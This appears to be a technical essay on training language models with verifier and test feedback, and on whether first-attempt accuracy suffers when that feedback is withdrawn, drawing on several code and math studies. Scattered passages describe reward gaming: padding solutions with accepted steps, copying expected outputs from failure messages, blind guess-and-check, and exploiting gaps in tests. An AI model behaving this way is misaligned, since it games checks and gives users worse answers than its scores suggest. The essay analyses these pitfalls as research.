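An unbiased signal is not necessarily useful. Ebi and colleagues built an artificial task whose states have five features. The actor observed the first two, and the reward depended almost entirely on the last two. Total reward over training, averaged over ten runs, was about 106,000 with an ordinary critic, 123,000 when the critic also received the last two features, and 119,000 when it received all five. The last two scores differ by much less than the spread between runs, so the test does not show that adding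 the irrelevant third feature did harm. On one of their twelve standard benchmarks, a memory game called Concentration, the critic with the full state had trouble converging, which they attribute to the many irrelevant details in that state. On another benchmark, an ordinary critic did best. None of these tasks involved a language model.

### Unbiased but slow

An unbiased update may still need an enormous number of episodes. Cai and colleagues prove this for the plain asymmetric algorithm when the policy and critic are tables with a separate entry for each history. Their result covers γ-observable environments, where observations always carry some information about the state. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) define γ-observability in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* as the condition that if two probability distributions over states differ by some amount, the resulting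 distributions over observations differ by at least γ times that amount.

The plain algorithm does a modest amount of computation per episode, so if a polynomial number of episodes were enough, it would find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. Golowich and colleagues had shown that no algorithm can do this in every such environment, even knowing all its rules, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Under that hypothesis, the number of episodes the plain algorithm needs must therefore grow faster than any polynomial.

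That hypothesis was that 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results that assumed it still hold in slightly weaker form under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which still rules out times such as 2^(n^0.99) for n variables.

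The result of Cai and colleagues can probably be rescued in this way. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, restate the planning bound as ruling out any running time of N^(o(log N)) for a problem of size N. Bounds like this usually come from translating a formula with n variables into a problem of size about 2^√n. A polynomial-time planner could then decide whether the formula is satisfiable in time 2^(c√n) for some constant c, which the older hypothesis also rules out.

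The argument does not depend on what the critic reads, so it is not an objection to privileged critics in particular. Cai and colleagues also propose a remedy that uses an estimate of the hidden state's distribution to update the policy for every short history at once. It needs only polynomially many episodes but requires more computation. A neural network shares what it learns across histories, so a worst case for tabular methods is weak evidence of how many rollouts a language model needs.

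### Scores as rewards for language models

For a language model, the history is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token or reasoning step. The privileged information may be a solution key, hidden tests or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict how highly a judge would rate an answer. A step-level verifier scores each step instead of only the finished answer. If the trainer uses these scores only to compute δ, or the advantages in GRPO, the model never reads a score, so nothing is missing from its prompt when the scorer is gone. If the trainer instead writes the verdict into the context before the next attempt, the model does read it, and the verdict will be missing from the prompt when the scorer is gone.

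Step-level rewards change the training objective, whereas a correct critic does not. Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for every step that the verifier accepts. A correct solution in three steps scores 1.3, but fifteen accepted steps that lead to a wrong answer score 1.5. The resulting policy may learn to pad its solutions, and if it does, it will also pad them in use.

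One way to avoid this is to reward progress. Let Φ(h) be an estimate of the chance of success given the text so far, h, and give each step a bonus of Φ(h′) − Φ(h), where h′ is the text after that step. The intermediate terms cancel in the sum, leaving the final Φ minus the initial one. If the trainer sets the final Φ to zero, the total bonus is −Φ of the prompt, which is the same for every answer to the question. The bonuses provide earlier feedback on which steps helped without changing which policy is best.

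### The same scorer at test time

Dependence can return if the developer keeps the scorer for use with the finished model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the scorer picks one. In a guided search, the scorer compares partial solutions and the model continues only the most promising ones. This is a defect only if users won't have the scorer, because test results obtained with it then overstate the performance users will get.

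Accuracy with and without feedback can differ greatly even when the weights are identical. Take a model that answers each problem correctly with probability 0.3. With eight independent samples and an oracle to choose among them, its accuracy is 1 − 0.7^8, or 94%, so removing the oracle lowers accuracy by 64 points. Replacing the oracle with a scorer that accepts every correct answer and a tenth of the wrong ones lowers accuracy to 79%. More samples could not raise accuracy above 81%, because 19% of the answers the scorer accepts are wrong.

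A model trained without the scorer would gain from it too, so this gap does not show that training made the model dependent. The harm comes when developers use the aided score to decide which model to keep. A second model might always solve 60% of the problems and never solve the rest. It would still score 60% with eight samples and an oracle, so a developer who compares best-of-eight scores will prefer the first model. A user who gets one answer and no scorer will then get a correct answer 30% of the time instead of 60%.

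Guided search can also shape the policy. If the trainer collects rollouts this way, the model is mostly trained to continue from steps that the scorer has approved, as in the fifty-step example with an oracle. The scorer therefore changes which situations the model learns from, even though it never appears in the prompt.

An evaluator can measure how much a scorer contributes by keeping the trained weights fixed and drawing one set of samples per problem. The accuracy of a single sample is the model's unaided accuracy. Taking the most common answer shows how much extra sampling helps without a scorer, and letting the scorer choose from the same samples (best-of-n) shows how much the scorer adds. Comparing a single sample directly with best-of-n would also credit the scorer with the gain from extra sampling.

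### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Keeping feedback out of the prompt does not ensure that the rewarded behaviour is sound. A model can simplify 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and get 1/4, which is correct. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives this full reward, and the update makes the model more likely to cross out digits. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the answer is 1/3. A step-level verifier might catch the mistake, but the model then learns to write steps that this verifier accepts, including any bad ones it misses.

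To detect this problem, an evaluator has to read the solutions or include test problems, such as 13/39, on which the faulty method gives the wrong answer. A feedback ablation will not detect it, because the prompt contains no feedback to remove. The theorems about unbiased critics do not rule it out either, since they concern the gradient of whatever reward the trainer chose.

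## Test results returned between attempts at a program

A verifier's output can also go into the prompt. In programming, the trainer runs the model's code against tests and shows the model the results before its next attempt. A coding agent may still get test results when deployed, but a user without tests may have to accept the model's first program.

### Public tests in the prompt, private tests in the reward

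In *RLEF* (reinforcement learning with execution feedback), Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. Each problem has a few public tests, often just one, and a larger set of private tests that contestants cannot see.

The model reads a problem and writes a Python program, which the trainer runs on the public tests. If a test fails, the trainer adds the result, such as an error message or the expected and actual outputs, to the prompt and asks for another attempt. The dialogue ends when a program passes the public tests or after the third attempt. The trainer then checks the last program against all the tests, public and private. It gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise, with a penalty of 0.2 for any response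 that contains no valid code. The private tests guard against a model copying the expected outputs from the failure messages into its next program.

A correct program receives the same reward on the third attempt as on the first. For each attempt, the update compares the final reward with a critic's estimate, so it can make a wrong first program more likely if the final reward is higher than that estimate.

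In one of their examples, the task is to find the largest remainder a mod b with l ≤ b ≤ a ≤ r, given two integers l and r of up to a billion. The trained 70B model first wrote a formula that printed 13 where the answer was 12. Its second program tried every b from l to r and ran out of time. The third calculated the best b directly and passed all the tests. A careful programmer could have rejected the second program without running it, because the problem states the limit of a billion. With test results available, the model could rely on the timeout instead of checking this itself.

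### Is the smaller model worse without test results?

Gehring and colleagues gave models three attempts at each problem, either showing them test results between attempts (multi-turn) or having them write three programs independently, given only the problem (single-turn). On the CodeContests test set, training raised the 8B model's multi-turn score from 10.5% to 16.0%, but its single-turn score fell from 11.8% to 9.7%. The 70B model improved in both conditions, from 27.4% to 40.1% in multi-turn and from 26.2% to 30.3% in single-turn.

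The 8B result looks like withdrawal harm, because the model improved with the feedback and got worse without it. The 70B result does not, since some of what that model learned carried over to prompts without feedback. But measuring withdrawal harm requires a matched control, and Gehring and colleagues trained one at each size. The table gives the scores in percent. They come from a separate set of estimates, so some differ by a few tenths from the figures above.

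| Model | Training | Validation, single-turn | Validation, multi-turn | Test, single-turn | Test, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 9.4 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| 8B | Single-turn | 10.3 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 8B | Multi-turn | 16.2 | 17.2 | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| 70B | None | 25.6 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| 70B | Single-turn | 28.3 | 31.1 | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| 70B | Multi-turn | 25.8 | 37.5 | 30.3 | 40.1 |

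On the test set, the 8B control lost almost as much as the model trained with feedback, so the withdrawal harm is only 0.4 points. Test results in the prompt cannot be the main cause of the decline, because the control also declined without them. On the validation set, the harm is −5.9 points, which means that training with feedback helped the 8B model work without it. The signs are reversed for the 70B model, with a harm of −3.0 points on the test set and +2.5 on the validation set.

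These sets contain 165 and 117 problems, so a difference of two or three points is only a few problems. The validation set was also used to choose which checkpoint to keep, which may inflate the validation scores. Two other benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, show no clearer sign of damage. The 8B model's single-turn score rose from 65.3% to 67.5% on one and fell from 58.3% to 57.0% on the other, while the 70B model improved on both.

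### Tests still choose the answer

The single-turn scores probably still depend on test feedback. Gehring and colleagues report 1@3, which allows one submission chosen from three samples, and they use an estimator from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) that submits only samples that pass the public tests. If they applied it unchanged to the three independent programs, the public tests were still used to choose which program to submit, even though the model no longer received error messages from them.

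Using test results to choose among candidate programs can raise accuracy considerably, but a user without tests cannot do this. In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega et al., 2025), a model with 1 billion parameters wrote five candidate programs at each turn for problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Picking a candidate at random gave a final accuracy of 37.9%, whereas picking one that passed the public tests gave 49.8%.

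A score based on three samples also depends on how varied they are. If training makes a model's programs more alike, the second and third samples add less, and the score can fall even when a typical program is no worse. Gehring and colleagues suspect that training reduced variety, because they found smaller gains with 100 samples per problem. They also found that both trained models made fewer errors on the public tests in their first programs, although more of those programs ran out of time. So the decline from 11.8% to 9.7% may not mean that a user who asks for one program gets a worse one. Measuring the share of first programs that pass the private tests would test this directly, and every training dialogue already contains a first program.

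### Replacing the messages with irrelevant ones

Gehring and colleagues also tested whether the trained models use the feedback or benefit only from the extra attempts. After each failure, they replaced the real feedback with feedback on a wrong solution to an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer programs. Pass@1, the chance that a single dialogue ends with a correct program, fell, and the drop grew as they allowed more attempts. Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten dialogues succeeds, hardly changed.

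The models evidently use the messages to correct particular mistakes. Without useful messages, they can still succeed by a form of guess-and-check, because they produce a range of plausible programs and, over ten dialogues, one of these is often right.

The experiment removes only part of what a user without tests would lose. Each dialogue still ended as soon as a program passed the real public tests, so no later attempt could replace a passing program. A request for another attempt was also an accurate signal that the model's last program had failed. The result therefore measures the value of the messages' contents, and it is weak evidence about first attempts, which the model writes before it receives any message.

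A further experiment removed the public test results during training. The 8B model always wrote three programs, even if an earlier one passed, and received only a request to try again between them. The resulting model solved 10.9% of test problems in the multi-turn condition, the same as the single-turn control and below the 16.0% from full training. Practice at writing several programs therefore did little on its own. Because the experiment changed both the messages and the stopping rule, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

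### When the first attempt gets most of the benefit

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model with 30 billion parameters to write Dafny, a language in which a programmer states what a program must do and a verifier tries to prove that it does. The model had up to four attempts at each problem. After each failure, its prompt contained the problem, its latest program and the verifier's messages. Success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75, so success on the fourth earned about 0.42.

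The share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%, mainly because the model learned to write better first programs. It hardly ever used the test results to repair a failed one. In the validation logs, 90 of 320 runs produced a verified program, 87 of them on the first attempt. Only 3 of the 233 runs that began with a failure recovered. In the training logs, the edits became empty or nearly empty in more than half of the runs that began with a failure.

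Part of the improvement came from learning the required output format. About 70% of the model's validation responses were malformed at the start, and only 1–2% were by the end. Tan's single-turn run used a different model, with 7 billion parameters, and Tan warns against attributing the difference between the runs to feedback. It is therefore unknown whether training with feedback makes a model worse at working without it. The later attempts, which followed feedback, added only three successes in those 320 runs, raising the success rate by about one percentage point.

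Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) compared more closely matched training conditions in *Kevin*. They trained two copies of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to write fast programs for graphics chips. One copy, the control, trained on single attempts, and the other trained on sequences of four attempts with test and timing results in between. They then sampled 128 independent first attempts per task from each copy and kept the best. The copy trained with feedback produced a correct program for 76% of tasks, against 73% for the control, but the control's programs were slightly faster, at 0.70 times the speed of the standard implementation against 0.65. When the 128 programs were instead sampled in sequences of eight attempts, the copy trained with feedback reached 1.10 times that speed and the control 0.85. Training with feedback thus did little harm to first attempts and helped a great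 deal with later ones. However, keeping the best of 128 programs requires a checker, so these figures are weak evidence about the single program a user would get.

### Sharing credit between attempts

*MURPHY* (2025) compares several ways of training on code feedback and measures performance on first attempts, which are made without any test results. Its simplest baseline, GRPO-MT, gives every program in a dialogue the reward earned by the last one. The paper's own method, also called MURPHY, samples eight programs per problem and up to eight revisions of each program that fails. Each program's initial reward is the share of tests it passes. In the main version, a failed program then receives the highest reward among itself and its revisions, so a program that passes 40% of the tests gets full credit if one revision passes them all.

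The comparison also includes Jain and colleagues' μCode, which collects dialogues, trains a verifier to score programs, and picks the highest-scoring program found for each problem. It then trains the model to write that program at every turn, including the first. Jain and colleagues justify this by noting that a program's correctness depends only on the problem, so the ideal answer is the same after any history. The model can also recover from a bad attempt in one step by writing the correct program. This makes u a small constant in Ross and colleagues' analysis, so errors grow in proportion to T rather than T².

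The argument applies to an ideal programmer, but a real model may overlook something it could have worked out from the problem. An error message can then reveal the oversight, as the timeout did in the remainder example. If the best program came from a third attempt, μCode trains the model to write it on the first attempt, without the messages that led to it. Jain and colleagues report that accuracy rises over successive turns, but their main comparison has no single-turn score for μCode.

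The table shows the results from *MURPHY* on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each cell gives the percentage solved on the first attempt, then the percentage solved within three attempts.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO-MT | μCode | MURPHY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7B | 37.2 / 46.0 | 39.0 / 41.9 | 35.2 / 41.5 | 45.5 / 52.2 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 74.2 / 80.1 | 70.3 / 82.1 | 73.6 / 83.3 | 79.7 / 86.6 |
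| Qwen3, 4B | 90.0 / 93.5 | 89.0 / 93.8 | 87.8 / 94.1 | 92.5 / 95.7 |

GRPO-MT made the 1.7B model worse on the first attempt but better within three attempts, the same pattern as in the 8B model of Gehring and colleagues. On MBPP, however, it raised the 1.7B model's first-attempt score from 43.5% to 46.0%. With OLMo on HumanEval, it improved the first-attempt score but lowered the score within three attempts. μCode slightly lowered first-attempt scores on HumanEval for all three models, but it raised the 4B model's score from 45.3% to 52.8% on the medium problems of LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark. MURPHY improved first attempts over the starting model in all of these comparisons. None of the comparisons includes a control trained on single attempts, so they cannot show whether ordinary training would have improved first attempts more.

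### What decides between improving and replacing

Suppose the first program is correct with probability p and, after a failure, the model repairs it with probability r. Success on either attempt has probability

S = p + (1 − p)r.

If r stays fixed, raising p by one point raises S by 1 − r points. A trainer who rewards only the final result therefore gives less extra reward for a better first attempt as repairs become more reliable, and none if repairs always work. In Tan's logs, only about 1% of failures led to a successful repair, so nearly all of the available reward had to come from better first programs, with or without the discount.

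Weak pressure could explain why first attempts stop improving, but not why they would get worse. For that, some other behaviour has to earn more. Suppose a model can choose between two kinds of first program. A careful one is correct 30% of the time, but its failures are obscure and the model repairs only 20% of them. A quick draft is correct 20% of the time, and its failures are easier to interpret, so the model repairs 40%. Then

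S_careful = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 and S_draft = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Training on the final result favours the draft, but accuracy is ten points lower for a user who sees only the first program. This resembles the shortcut example of Agrawal and colleagues, except that the model chooses before it has seen the feedback, so it only needs to have learned that feedback usually follows. The extra timeouts in the first programs of Gehring and colleagues' models are consistent with such a habit but do not establish it.

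Discounting late success by a factor γ changes the comparison to 0.3 + 0.14γ against 0.2 + 0.32γ. The careful program then scores higher if γ is below about 0.56. In this example, Tan's factor of 0.75 would be too high, but 0.4 would be low enough.

The experiments do not fit this logic neatly. Baronio and colleagues tried discount factors of 0.4 and 0.8, and rewarded each program with either the discounted sum of its own score and all later ones or the highest discounted score among them. The sum with a factor of 0.4 gave the best results over eight attempts but did worse on the first. Their scores also reward faster programs, and the sum adds credit for every good program in the sequence, so this reward is only loosely comparable to a simple bonus for early success.

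*MURPHY* compares two ways of rewarding a failed program that is then revised. The main version gives the program full credit if one revision succeeds, which should weaken the incentive to get the first attempt right. If every program in a group is either correct or has a perfect revision, all the rewards are equal and the update does not favor the programs that were correct at first. The alternative version averages a failed program's own reward with the mean reward of its revisions. A program that passes 40% of the tests and has revisions averaging 50% then gets 0.45, while a correct first program gets 1. Yet OLMo's first-attempt score on HumanEval was higher with full credit (45.5%) than with averaging (37.4%), and the 1.7B model's scores were within about a point of each other.

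One explanation is that generous credit provides a learning signal on hard problems where no first program is right. When only some failures lead to a perfect revision, the update can still favour those programs over the rest, which may improve first attempts more than the weaker incentive harms them. This would also fit Tan's result that partial rewards for programs that at least compiled helped the model before it could prove much. None of these experiments varied the credit rule, the reliability of repairs and the size of the model separately, so the explanation remains a guess.

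Trainers can protect the first attempt. *MusaCoder* (2026), another system for graphics chips, trains the model on single attempts before it introduces feedback, then uses a mechanism called PrimeEcho to maintain the incentive for a good first attempt during multi-turn training. A more drastic option is to have a separate model make the repairs. Gehring and colleagues tried this with their single-turn 8B model. Its weights did not change, so its first attempts could not get worse. The two models together solved 12.6% of the test problems within three attempts, compared with 16.0% for the single model trained to do both jobs.

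## Guessing and checking when checks are cheap

Test results help a model repair a program because they show what went wrong. A bare verdict of right or wrong can also raise accuracy, because the model can guess and check, making quick guesses until the verifier accepts one. A model that learned in training to depend on guess-and-check would do badly for a user who has no verifier and has to take the first answer.

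### When guessing pays

Suppose that each guess is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and that an oracle checks up to k of them. All k guesses are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so

aided accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Without the oracle, the model cannot tell which guess is right, and its accuracy is p.

Suppose a model can either guess or reason carefully. A guess takes 1 unit of computation and is right 20% of the time. Careful reasoning takes 8 units and is right 60% of the time. With 8 units, the model can make eight guesses or reason carefully once.

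| Use of 8 units | Accuracy with an oracle | Accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|
| Eight guesses | 83% | 20% |
| One careful answer | 60% | 60% |

With the oracle, guessing would still do better even if each guess were much less accurate. Setting 1 − (1 − p)^8 equal to 0.6 gives p = 1 − 0.4^(1/8), so guessing breaks even when each guess is right about 11% of the time. Guessing also stays ahead with a larger budget. With 16 units and an oracle, sixteen guesses reach 97% and two careful answers reach 84%. Because the oracle ends the search at the first success, a budget of eight guesses uses only 4.2 on average.

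Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result therefore favours guessing, just as it favours the shortcut in Agrawal and colleagues' example. If the model keeps guessing after the oracle is removed, and a control trained on single answers always reasons carefully, the withdrawal harm is 40 points.

A reward for succeeding within k tries can lower first-attempt accuracy even when the model has no low-effort way of working to switch to. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of succeeding within k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a small increase in p raises this chance by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. With five tries, this factor is 3.3 on a hard problem with p = 0.1 and 0.0005 on an easy one with p = 0.9. If an update raises p to 0.11 on the hard problem and lowers it to 0.8 on the easy one, average success within five tries rises, but average single-try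 accuracy falls by 4.5 percentage points. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that a small enough update for success within k tries will lower single-try accuracy when the gradients of the two objectives conflict, and gives an example with k = 5.

### What the calculation assumes

In the table, checks use no units. If a check uses as many units as a guess, 8 units allow only four checked guesses, which reach 59%, and careful reasoning does slightly better.

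It also treats all problems as equally easy to guess. Suppose instead that guesses are right 40% of the time on half the problems and never right on the other half. The average success rate per guess is still 20%, but eight guesses now solve only 49% of the problems, because extra guesses don't help with the half that are never guessed correctly.

Guesses may also repeat one another. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that two independent samples agree with probability Σ q(y)², where q(y) is the probability of answer y. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time will therefore repeat itself in at least 81% of pairs. If that answer is wrong, most of the later guesses add nothing. But a model that keeps track of its failed guesses can repeat itself less often than the formula predicts. When a question has five possible answers,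 eight independent blind guesses have an 83% chance of including the right one, whereas five guesses without repetition are certain to include it.

### Stopping at the right answer

In 2023, several papers reported that language models could improve their reasoning by reviewing and revising their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced the gains to the use of reference answers during revision. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer a question, look for problems in the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. As in the earlier papers, they stopped as soon as an answer matched the reference, so the model could not change a correct answer. They then repeated the test without using the reference to decide when to stop.

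The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts).

| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Two rounds with an oracle | Two rounds without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
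| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Revision raised every score with the oracle and lowered every score without it. The oracle lets the model retry wrong answers and keeps it from revising right ones. Without the oracle, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Its score on CommonSenseQA fell sharply, perhaps because the wrong options often look relevant and asking the model to find problems encourages it to switch.

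Huang and colleagues tested how much the oracle could do alone by replacing the models' revisions on CommonSenseQA with random guesses among the options not yet tried. Each question has five options, so two guesses from the remaining four correct half of the wrong answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy rises from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with its own revisions. GPT-4's rises from 82.0% to 91.0%, well above the 85.5% it reached with its own revisions. Four guesses would bring either model to 100%. A gain measured with an oracle is therefore not evidence that a model can correct its reasoning.

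These results don't show that withdrawing feedback harms a model, because Huang and colleagues did not train the models and had no controls. The results are also old, and the smaller differences are uncertain because the HotpotQA test had only 100 questions and the other GPT-4 tests had 200 each. But the random baseline follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any model that can keep answering until it is right.

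### Training with "try again"

Liu and colleagues built the same stopping rule into training. They trained their main model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. After each wrong answer, they added only a message such as "try again" to the prompt. The episode ended at the first correct answer or after a fixed number of attempts, usually five. They also trained a control from the same starting point with one attempt per episode.

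The control became a poor guesser. In about 70% of the cases where it failed a problem five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer all five times. Liu and colleagues found a similar loss of variety in open models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. After that training, the share of distinct answers fell from 78.0% to 65.7% in a model with 32 billion parameters, and from 38.0% to 15.4% in one with 1.5 billion.

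Training with "try again" and a penalty for repeating an answer raised the share of distinct answers from 80% to over 90%. On the same kind of problem, success within five attempts rose from 52.3% before training to 88.5% after training with "try again", compared with 79.7% for the control. First-attempt accuracy was about the same as the control's or slightly higher. By this measure, withdrawing the feedback did no harm, and the model had gained an ability that is useful when a user says an answer is wrong.

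Liu and colleagues also tested the model with a blank in place of the "try again" message. The model still did better than one trained with blanks. Like the test with irrelevant error messages, this test removed only part of the feedback, because the stopping rule still revealed which answers were wrong.

One of their transcripts shows the model guessing before any of this training. It had to solve a puzzle for X, a whole number from −2 to 2. Over five attempts it answered 2, 0, −1, 1 and −1, without ever adding up the puzzle's numbers in its written reasoning. The fourth answer, 1, was correct, but the checker rejected it, probably because the model wrote "X = 1" instead of "1". The model then went back to −1, though it would have had a reason to keep 1 if it had worked that answer out.

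In another transcript, produced after training, the model found the right value for an unknown entry in a matrix on its third attempt and was rewarded, but the same response gave a wrong formula for the matrix's inverse. As with the crossed-out sixes in 16/64, training reinforced the mistake along with the answer.

### Which attempt gets the credit

When every attempt is checked, the trainer can reward each one separately. *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this in GRPO, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH problems and text mazes. The model had two or four attempts and was told after each one only whether it was right.

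The standard rule, like GRPO-MT, scores every attempt by the final result. What Ildiz and colleagues call the naive rule scores each attempt by its own verdict. Their calibrated rule uses the same verdicts but multiplies the update for each attempt by the estimated probability that all later attempts would fail. If second attempts succeed 80% of the time, the first attempt gets a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 1. The first attempt's weight matches the 1 − r in the earlier calculation for program repair, where r was the chance of a successful repair.

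Ildiz and colleagues prove that the calibrated rule follows the true gradient of success within K attempts, assuming that an attempt's chance of success does not depend on what the earlier answers were. They also show that the naive rule gives extra weight to early attempts. They describe this as a bias, which it is for aided accuracy, but it is an advantage for someone who will see only the first answer.

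The experiments on MATH and the mazes fit this analysis. The calibrated rule gave the highest success within two attempts, mainly because the model corrected more of its failures on the second. The naive rule did better on the first attempt and needed the fewest attempts overall. It is the study's closest match to an unaided control because it trains each first attempt on that attempt's own verdict, much as single-attempt training does. The comparison suggests that training for success within several attempts reduces first-attempt accuracy somewhat. However, most of the results are curves from single runs, and a real control would have had no second attempts.

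In a synthetic task from the same study, guessing is the best any model can do. The model has to give a shortest path through a chain of numbered states, and one of two states near the end, chosen at random for each episode, is a trap. The first attempt can succeed at most half the time. Two independent attempts would succeed 75% of the time, while a model that switches to the other state after a failure could always succeed by the second attempt. Accuracy stalled near 75% and then rose further, and it rose soonest under the calibrated rule. Learning to guess does no harm here, because careful reasoning could not have found the trap.

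### Has any model learned to guess?

None of these experiments shows a model replacing careful reasoning with guessing because training rewarded guessing. Huang and colleagues imposed the repeated guessing at test time, and Gehring and colleagues likewise gave their coding models the irrelevant error messages at test time.

The training experiments also lack the incentive to guess in the worked example, where the same 8 units can be used for eight guesses or one careful answer. Ildiz and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens for each attempt at a MATH problem, and the prompts of Liu and colleagues also limited each response separately. Under such a rule, a hasty answer leaves no extra tokens for later attempts, so the model might as well use the full allowance every time. Answers did become shorter during training in the runs of Ildiz and colleagues. A habit of guessing would shorten answers,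 but so would more efficient reasoning, and accuracy was rising.

A direct test would be to train one model with a single token budget that it can divide freely between reasoning and guesses that get checked, train a control model without the checks, and compare the two when each gives only one answer per problem.

Rewards that shrink with each attempt also discourage guessing. Liu and colleagues worried about "blind trial-and-error" and halved the reward for each further attempt. In the worked example, halving would cut the expected reward for eight guesses from 0.83 to 0.33, below the 0.6 for a careful answer. Any discount factor below about 0.85 would give careful reasoning the higher expected reward. In their experiments, the discount reduced the number of attempts by roughly 10% without lowering the success rate.

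In the worked example, guessing would earn 0.49 under the milder discount that Tan used for Dafny programs. In Tan's training logs, 242 of the 256 verified programs passed on the first attempt, and the average number of attempts fell during training. This is evidence that access to a checker does not by itself lead to guessing, though retries succeeded too rarely to earn much reward.

Another possible remedy is to withhold the oracle from some episodes. In the worked example, the two strategies do equally well if about 37% of episodes lack the oracle and the model cannot tell in advance which ones.

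### Choosing an answer without an oracle

A model without an oracle can still generate several answers and take the most common one. Whether this helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If the wrong 80% of guesses in the worked example are spread evenly over forty different answers, a vote among eight guesses is right about 47% of the time, compared with 20% for a single guess. A careful answer uses the same compute and is still more likely to be right. If one wrong answer turns up 30% of the time, it will usually beat the right one, and adding more guesses makes this more likely.

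Voting therefore recovers part of the oracle's benefit when errors are scattered, as they may be in arithmetic. It does not help with blind guesses on a multiple-choice test, where every option is equally likely to be chosen. More elaborate procedures are not necessarily better. Huang and colleagues found that debate among several copies of a model did no better than a vote among the same number of answers.

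### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Most available checkers are imperfect. Let c be the probability that a checker accepts a correct answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the model keeps guessing until the checker accepts, the accepted answer is correct with probability

cp / (cp + f(1 − p)).

In the worked example, a checker that accepts all correct answers and 10% of wrong ones limits accuracy to 71%, however many guesses the model makes. Eight guesses reach 66%, which is better than careful reasoning. If the checker accepts one in six wrong answers, the limit falls to 60%. If it accepts a larger share, a single careful answer is more accurate than any number of guesses.

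In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured such ceilings on short programming problems. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the checker and much larger test sets to decide which programs were correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted them to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because their lists contained only whole numbers.

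Weaker models produced more of these false positives. For many of them, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unchecked program from the stronger GPT-4o, so even unlimited sampling could not match GPT-4o's accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that the larger test sets catch every error, so the true accuracy limits may be even lower.

More samples can even make results worse, because the problems that remain after several rejections are mostly the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 8B is right 87% of the time on the easier 58% of HumanEval problems and 13% of the time on the rest. With a checker that accepts a quarter of wrong programs, 96% of accepted programs are correct on the easy problems but only 37% on the hard ones. One rejection raises the probability that a problem is hard from 42% to 83%, so each further sample is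 more likely than the first to produce a wrong program that the checker accepts.

When an undetected bug was counted as doing four times as much harm as a correct program does good, the best number of samples was five or fewer for all four Llama models plotted. When the harm was counted as high enough, the best number was zero. These results come from two sets of short exercises with human-written tests. Tests written by a model might also reject correct programs.

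Stroebl and colleagues also warn that a model trained with an imperfect checker may learn to exploit gaps in the tests, though they did not train any models.

### When search is the right method

Guess-and-check is a form of search, and it is a good method when a reliable checker will be available in use. A proof checker accepts no invalid proofs, so a model's failed attempts do no harm to a user who has one, even if most attempts fail. In the worked example, this user gets 83% instead of 60%, and the large feedback gap is not a defect.

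The effort needed to check an answer may still differ between training and use. A trainer with a solution key can check eight guesses with almost no effort. If the user has to check answers by hand, the same procedure requires 4.2 checks per problem on average, and on one problem in six the user will reject all eight guesses. A careful answer that is right 60% of the time may be more useful to that user. Training the model to check its own answers is one way to reduce this work.

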